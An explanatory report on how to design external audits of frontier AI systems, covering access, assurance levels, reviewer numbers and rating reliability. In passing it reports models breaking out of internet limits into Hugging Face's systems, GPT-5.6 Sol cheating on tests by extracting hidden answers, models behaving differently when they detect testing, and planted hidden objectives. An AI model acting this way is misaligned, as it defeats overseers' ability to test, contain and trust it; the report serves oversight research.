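# Designing external audits of frontier AI systems: how many reviewers, what rubric, when and how often

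## What an external audit is and who takes part

In an external audit of a frontier AI system, people whom the developer does not employ examine the system, or the developer's safety practices, and state a conclusion. Frontier systems are general-purpose AI models and products at or near the best current performance; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Auditors depend on the developer, the company that builds the system, for access to the model and any internal records, and for the time to examine them. They often get access only days before the public does.

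Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" more strictly. They distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation that runs it. They define a frontier AI audit as a combination of the two that assesses the company against relevant standards, using deep, secure access to non-public information. Practice at the end of 2025 fell short of that. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and assessments typically covered one model at one date, under confidential contracts that differed from case to case. The looser definition includes these assessments too, so readers can infer very little from the word "audit" alone about how far to trust a result.

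A developer's own testing is not an external audit, however large it is. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. It counted roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks, defined the flags and had a product to release, so this was not an independent check, though the count may well be right.

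By contrast, anyone can run a benchmark on a public model and publish the score without asking the developer. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the evaluation group METR labels each report it lists either "partnership", as with its tests of GPT-5, or "no company involvement", as with its tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If a model is closed, a tester who has no arrangement with the company has the same access as a customer, which means using the released version with its safeguards on and seeing none of the company's records.

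A legal compliance check determines whether a company has met its statutory duties. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit compliance. An auditor could in principle do much of that from documents, without testing a model. In autumn 2026, no comparable law required tests of the models themselves, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The European Union's code of practice does require outside evaluations, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

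### The parties

One estimate reported by NPR puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. It takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free usage. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Transluce is a research nonprofit. Its head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills that could help someone misuse biology.

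Commercial evaluators are newer to the work. In September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found no discussion of this possible conflict of interest in the press releases.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government institutes that test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments that works on common methods of measurement (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

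Developers supply the system and much of the evidence about it. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise.

### From GPT-4 to embedded assessments

The practice began in March 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals reported on GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers. The British government started building its testing team that November, and in December, according to METR, ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit under the name METR. For the next two years outside testers mostly gave models questions and tasks through an interface, but in October 2025 METR also reviewed a developer's written argument, Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a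 pilot on the AI agents they use internally, which covered four weeks from mid-February 2026 and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning an audit in which outsiders work with the company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had employee-level access at Anthropic by mid-October.

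The visit to OpenAI followed an incident during internal testing in which the company's models bypassed limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's internal monitoring and containment had failed, and testing a finished model through an interface does not examine those safeguards. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded assessments.

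### One ordinary audit, start to finish

Most audits are still of the older kind. METR and SecureBio both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, and their testing shows the usual order of events and how much of it the developer controls.

An external audit starts with an agreement, and the developer decides whether to enter one. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published text. The agreement also sets the time available, but the developer can still shorten it, as when SecureBio accepted five business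 days with GPT-6 Astra and received four.

The developer then chooses which versions of the model the testers get, which safeguards to switch off and which documents to share. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training) and a "railfree" version, which has no filters and has not learned to refuse requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. SecureBio worked with several checkpoints and based its results on one that, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The careful wording is justified, because a tester who can reach the model only through an interface can hardly confirm that customers will get the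 same version.

Which version of a model auditors test can change what they find. SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused, but the railfree version found a known, though impractical, way past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. Testing only the launch candidate would not have revealed this ability.

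Auditors have the most freedom in the testing itself. SecureBio chose its own methods: four sets of knowledge questions, three sets of multi-step tasks and open-ended sessions with its scientists. METR ran its suite of software tasks, which estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The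 developer's selection of evidence can therefore influence the auditor's conclusions even in the part of the audit that outsiders run.

The auditors then write a draft and the developer comments on it. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing the public version. Sato, a METR employee, later wrote that METR had redacted details of a checklist of questions OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. He wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions. But METR acknowledges in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's checklist answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

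The contract determines how far a developer's comments can go. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidentiality, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them hide unfavourable findings. That policy is hard to reconcile with Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026), which places SecureBio in the lowest of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers, where publication needs the company's approval.

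The last steps are the release and the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests on a new model. The developer writes the card and decides how much of the outsiders' work to include. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, and some omit their names. SecureBio publishes a separate report partly so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The developer also chooses the release date. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on 26 June, the day METR published. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after that, and found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

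### Two ways to be wrong

An audit can give false assurance by reaching a favourable conclusion about a system that has the flaw the auditors were looking for. It can also raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw that is absent or far less serious than the report suggests. A credible audit keeps both errors rare and gives readers reason to believe that both are rare.

Ordinary decisions about method can lead an audit to understate or overstate a model's ability. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, software tools or extra training. Weak elicitation understates what the model can do, while using the same tasks for elicitation and for the final test overstates it. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that both errors are possible with a single data set, since an auditor relying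 on the 11-hour figure might miss a dangerous ability and one relying on the 270-hour figure might report an ability the model lacks.

When a model can tell that it is being tested, auditors find it harder to rule out flaws they have missed. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had not caught, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened that assessment. Discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, whose faults were fairly easy to see, METR said it could be more worried by a successor with far fewer visible faults, because that successor might have learned to avoid detection.

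A little arithmetic shows what this means for a reader. Let *p* be the share of systems that have the flaw, *m* the chance that the audit misses it and *a* the chance of a false alarm on a sound system. Among systems that receive a favourable conclusion, the share that are flawed is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

Suppose that 20 in 100 systems have the flaw and that audits never raise false alarms. An audit that misses one flaw in ten passes 82 systems, of which 2 (about 2 per cent) are flawed. An audit that misses eight in ten passes 96, of which 16 (about 17 per cent) are flawed. Both audits could publish the same favourable conclusion. False alarms also make warnings less reliable. If the better audit flagged a quarter of the sound systems as well, 20 of its 38 warnings would be wrong.

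Nobody knows *m* or *a* for a real audit of a frontier model, and a reader outside the company cannot repeat the tests to find out. Some of the secrecy is legitimate. When METR published its findings on the pace of AI development at Anthropic in November 2026, after work begun earlier that year, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

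Readers can still inspect the audit's design: which versions the auditors had and for how long, who chose the tests, which facts they took on the developer's word and who could alter the text. Brundage and colleagues base their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves, largely on how much the auditors must take on trust. An auditor's record is evidence too. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR worked from material that Anthropic had supplied and still concluded in public that the company's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This shows that an unfavourable conclusion can get through the process, though one verdict is not enough to establish how often METR misses flaws.

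## Deciding what the audit must establish and what access that needs

Auditors should begin by drafting the conclusion they hope to publish, because different conclusions need different evidence. For example, they might conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send prompts to a model and receive its answers.) Or they might conclude that the company followed its own release rules for that model. Both conclusions are close to examples that Brundage and colleagues give.

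To test the claim about cyberattacks, auditors need versions of the model with the safeguards off, a set of hard hacking tasks and people who know how to break into software. Three weeks may be enough. To test the claim about release rules, which hacking tasks can't do, auditors need the release checklists, the records of who decided what, and any warnings that staff gave management. They also need interviews in several departments, because someone can tick a box without doing the work. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of audit to take months.

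The evidence an audit needs also depends on the exact wording of its conclusion. "We found no evidence" can be true even if the search was poor, so the conclusion should name the versions tested, the safeguards in place, the methods and the time. "The model cannot help with new kinds of cyberattack" is a much stronger claim. To support it, auditors would have to show that they had drawn out about as much ability as a determined attacker could, which may mean retraining the model as well as prompting it. A claim that the company has no undisclosed training runs is even harder to support, because auditors would have to account for the company's computing power.

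### How an accurate finding can mislead

Even if the claim about cyberattacks is correct, a reader may take it to mean that the company has its cyber risks under control, which the auditors never examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from an examination of one part. They describe four ways it happens.

The most obvious risk is that auditors examine the wrong model. A developer usually runs many at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For instance, an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could still have missed the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in.

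Developers can also change a system without changing the model itself. They adjust the instructions placed before each conversation, the filters on questions and answers, the tools the model can use and the rules that decide which model handles a request. If a developer relaxes a filter the week after an audit, the auditors' figures for harmful answers no longer describe what customers get.

Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may complete the same job when an agent program divides it into many harmless-looking steps. An auditor who tests only the bare model could also raise a false alarm, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

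Finally, a company may protect its public interface well but its internal systems badly. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

More testing of the same model would not fix any of this, because it would only reduce uncertainty about that model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Few audits have the access or money for that. A small audit can still limit its claim to what its evidence supports and list the assumptions needed to apply it more widely. For example, the auditors might report that they tested one checkpoint between two dates, that the company said this was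 the version on sale, and that nobody checked the internal versions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at higher levels can rule out more abstraction errors and, eventually, deliberate deception.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a small number of months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
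| Access | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off; a few documents about the audited system | Some model internals; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs; staff interviews | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware |
| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors if needed | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay; an oversight body | Accredited auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
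| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
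| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

This is a proposal, and its entries on what each level can detect are expectations. Nobody has tested them by sending auditors of different levels to look for the same flaw. The proposal gives its costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. A designer can use them to see that moving up a level could double or triple the cost of an audit, but they are too rough to use in a budget.

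An assurance level also measures how confident auditors are in their conclusion, whatever it is. They could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In practice, the first two levels differ most in where auditors get their facts. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of both. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not be an audit by the standards of some other fields, and that its conclusions soon go out of date. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 engagement is expected to be.

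The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Beyond that, they would base the level on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do and how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners. However, the level must also be high enough to test the claim being audited. Three AAL-1 audits might cost as much as one AAL-2 audit, but all three could fail to detect that a company ignores its own release rules.

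### What each kind of access adds

The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time to use both.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. They may get far more access than a customer does, such as several checkpoints, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off filters. Reading the chain of thought helps them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their skill at prompting.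 They may easily miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Evaluators might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model considers each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These are valuable for rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives one particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it:

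1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95.

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can calculate the probability of that answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, so the evaluator still needs to sample as well.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluators' own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the most a model could do if someone misused it. An auditor would want this access before claiming that a model cannot do something.

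White-box access is complete access to a model. Evaluators can read and change its activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and fine-tune it towards any objective they choose. The main argument for giving evaluators this much access is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with Brundage's institute AVERI, cites an experiment with OpenAI on its model o3. Researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked, which they could not have done with read-only access. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages in which o3 supposed it was in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

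Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect test awareness. Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken test awareness inside the model at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research would benefit from the access it asks for, but these results come from developers' own frontier models and are a good reason to distrust a black-box finding that a model behaves well.

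Information about the model also matters. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: its training data, its configuration when deployed, the company's own tests and its safety measures. Even a short document can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For instance, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its standing instructions may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was told not to answer.

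More of one kind of access cannot always make up for less of another. A complete description of the training data may not help evaluators who are searching for a backdoor through an API, and documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. The code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got about a week.

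The authors combine the three parts into access levels AL1 to AL3, which are easy to confuse with the assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It suits very large jumps in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

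They match these levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read the code differently. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers in January 2026 but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" are too vague to put in an agreement. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to compute log-probabilities, in their lowest assurance level and describe access at that level as black-box. Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box. An auditor should instead list each permission by name.

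### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether access improves an audit by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, without telling them what the objective was or how the model had acquired it. Three of the teams found it. Their methods included prompting the model, examining its internal features, and searching its training data. The last two are not possible through an ordinary API.

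The experiment shows that people can find a planted objective without knowing what to look for, but it is weak evidence about how much access matters. If one of the four teams had failed by chance, it would have been the team with the least access one time in four. Teams also differ in skill, and the experiment tested only one model with one flaw.

A larger follow-up had less favourable results for white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with public weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times in each set-up. It had ordinary chat access and, in most set-ups, one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

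With chat access alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without touching the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from example conversations. One white-box tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

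Part of the problem was the agent doing the investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tried alone but did not help the agent, because it neglected them, could not separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. A human specialist might have done better. Access to internals is therefore worth requesting only if the team includes people who know how to use it. Permission to prompt a model outside its chat format seems useful for the little access it requires, since an auditor doesn't need to see any weights.

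The success rates overstate how well a real audit would do, because auditors cannot publish ten guesses and take credit for the best one. The experiment also measured only missed flaws, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent knew there was one to find. It did not measure how often the same agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

How researchers plant a flaw can also affect which tools find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published sets of small "model organisms", which are models trained to have a flaw so that people can study it. They found that the training had often also made the models worse at conversation or made their reasoning less natural. They then tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions from its middle layers, on 19 models in one set. It worked better on models that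 had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An experimenter who tests the tool on damaged models could therefore underestimate it.

The experiments may also overstate the benefit of white-box access. Wang and colleagues found that training on invented documents left telltale traces in a model's activations. White-box tools helped in *AuditBench* on models trained this way, so some of that gain may come from how the researchers planted the behaviour. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training might leave no such traces. The planted-flaw experiments are the best controlled evidence available, but they do not justify a general rule that white-box auditors find more. The case for white-box access is stronger for particular claims, above all the claim that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects signs of testing.

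### The security objection

Every outsider with deep access is another person who could leak a model or have a password stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, makes this case in detail. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper lists seven risks, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the work ends, and rates each type of access against them.

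Permission to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest kind of access, though it includes fine-tuning, one of the most useful tools an evaluator can have. It is rated high-risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and access that outlasts the audit. Read-only access to the internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary prompting also carries risks, since someone can use a model's answers to train a copy.

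In the report's closest example to an audit gone wrong, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other examples involve criminals, rival companies or contractors. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are indicative expert judgements. They make a good case that deep access could go badly wrong, but there is too little evidence to estimate how often it would.

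They recommend that developers match the protection to the risk rather than keep auditors out. The protections they suggest are logins that expire automatically, records of each session, work areas from which nobody can export files, and access only to what each test requires.

Others reply that evaluators can use a model's internals without having a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they want while the model stays on the developer's machines. A leak like LLaMA's would then be much harder. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations at the developer's premises but considered them unfeasible at the time. METR and Redwood Research have since worked inside OpenAI, so on-site evaluations are now more feasible.

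Apollo Research proposes that if a company's own testers used some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they do not need it. This is a sensible starting point for negotiation because the company has already judged the method useful. It does not fully answer the security objection, since outside evaluators may not work under the same controls as employees. Apollo Research says that protected environments could solve this problem but leaves the technical details to future work. Some of the more ambitious tools are still immature. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI of secure hardware designed to protect both the company's model and the evaluators' tests, but it covered only small systems not in commercial use.

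When auditors work on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see the test questions and could train later models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want environments that both hide the tests from the developer and protect the model from the evaluators. Until those exist at full scale, auditors should find out who can read their session records and keep some of the tests they plan to reuse off the developer's systems.

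The objection is strongest against giving outsiders a copy of the weights or letting them alter a model that customers use. It is much weaker against letting them study activations on a separate copy under supervision. It hardly arises for many of the claims an audit might check. For example, auditors checking whether a company followed its release rules need access to its records and staff, but not to the weights.

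## How many reviewers and how many teams

An audit may need more than one reviewer because one person misses flaws, because a single score depends too much on who gives it, or because nobody is an expert in every field relevant to the claim. Adding reviewers helps with each problem at a different rate. Five reviewers may be enough to get a reliable score for a company's release process but far too few to find a rare flaw in a model. If the audit lacks a security engineer, adding biologists won't supply the missing expertise.

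### Finding more flaws

Suppose that every reviewer has the same chance, *p*, of finding a particular flaw, and that the reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.3, three reviewers find 66 per cent of flaws on average, five find 83 per cent and ten find 97 per cent. Each new reviewer adds less than the one before. In a system with 20 flaws, the first reviewer finds an average of six, the fifth adds between one and two, and the tenth adds about a quarter of a flaw.

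This model comes from work on software, where developers wanted to know how many people should try out a design. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which either ordinary users tried an interface while an experimenter watched or evaluators inspected it themselves. The average value of *p* was 0.31, which is why 0.3 is a common choice for examples, but the values ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest was for a suite of office programs, the largest system in the set, where 15 users ran into 145 problems and 76 of those affected only one user each. When *p* is 0.12, five people would find 47 per cent of the problems, compared with 83 per cent when *p* is 0.3.

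A frontier model is much larger than a 1990s office suite, and its worst flaws may be rarer. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw, five reviewers have a 23 per cent chance between them, and an audit would need 45 reviewers to reach 90 per cent.

Choosing reviewers with more expertise can help more than adding reviewers. In one of the studies, three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. On average, a person with no special training found 22 per cent of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41 per cent, and a specialist in both usability and that kind of system found 60 per cent. Based on Nielsen and Landauer's fitted values, two people with both specialties would together find 82 per cent of the problems, and it would take eight untrained people to find more.

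The right number also depends on how much harm a flaw would do if everyone missed it. In a medium-sized example, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the return per dollar was highest with four evaluations, but that further evaluations were worth their cost up to the sixteenth. A missed flaw in a frontier model could do far more harm than a usability flaw in ordinary software, so an auditor has reason to use more evaluations than a software company would. However, nobody can reliably estimate that harm in dollars, so the calculation gives no exact number for an audit.

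### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that any reviewer could find any flaw. Suppose instead that half the flaws are invisible to all reviewers, and that each reviewer finds each of the others with probability 0.6. A single reviewer still finds 30 per cent of all flaws on average. Five reviewers find 99 per cent of the visible flaws but only 49 per cent of all flaws, and even a hundred reviewers could not find more than 50 per cent.

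Reviewers of AI systems can easily all miss the same problems. They may all have the same filtered version of the model or use the same set of test questions. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well for all of them. In these cases, a new kind of access or a different method would help more than another reviewer.

Even without a complete blind spot, the formula is too optimistic if some flaws are harder to find than others. The first few reviewers find the easy flaws, and later reviewers mostly find the same ones again. An auditor who calculates *p* from those early results will expect the search to finish sooner than it does.

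### Making a score more reliable

Some audits list flaws and also give a rating, such as a mark out of five for a company's safeguards. Reviewers who see the same evidence may give different ratings. Statisticians measure how consistent ratings are by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. Reliability runs from 0, where scores depend entirely on the reviewer and on chance, to 1, where any reviewer would give the same score.

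Averaging several scores leaves the part the reviewers agree on unchanged, while their individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* reviewers:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.4, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has 0.77. Six reviewers reach 0.80, but it takes 14 to reach 0.90.

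No comparable data exist for AI audits. The nearest large body of evidence comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers judge long technical documents against loose criteria. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single review. *Why do reviewers disagree* analyzed 134,000 reviews of grant applications at four funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. The average of all the reviewers' scores for an application had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. By the formula, the funders would need between 10 and 19 reviewers per application to reach 0.80.

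*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a simulation by the US National Institutes of Health which found that four reviewers per application was ideal, though the researchers admitted that even the agency would find this difficult. The review suggests at least three as a realistic compromise. Three is also a sensible minimum for an audit that publishes a rating, because when two reviewers disagree, there is no way to tell which of them is unusual.

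Training reviewers is an alternative to adding more of them. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some of 75 public health professors a short training video before asking them all to score summaries of grant proposals. Those who watched it agreed more with each other, chose more accurate scores and spent longer reading the criteria. Training could save a lot of money, since if it raised the reliability of a single score from 0.40 to 0.57, it would achieve as much as doubling the number of reviewers.

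### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, have twice tested how much a decision depends on who makes it. Each time, they sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, each normally with at least three reviewers and a chair who recommended a decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the 2014 experiment and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported on the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

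| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, though not by much. The 2021 figure may slightly understate disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, disagreement rises to 26.6 per cent. However, some papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for papers that the chairs had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16.0 per cent.

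In 24 cases in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An audit team whose members all agree could likewise reach a conclusion that another team would reject, and readers could not know this unless a second team had looked at the same evidence.

The committees agreed least about rare verdicts. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. They disagreed partly because of taste, since the organisers also considered how many people would find a paper interesting. But the committees agreed little more on which papers to flag for ethical concerns, a task closer to an auditor's. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, again with three in common.

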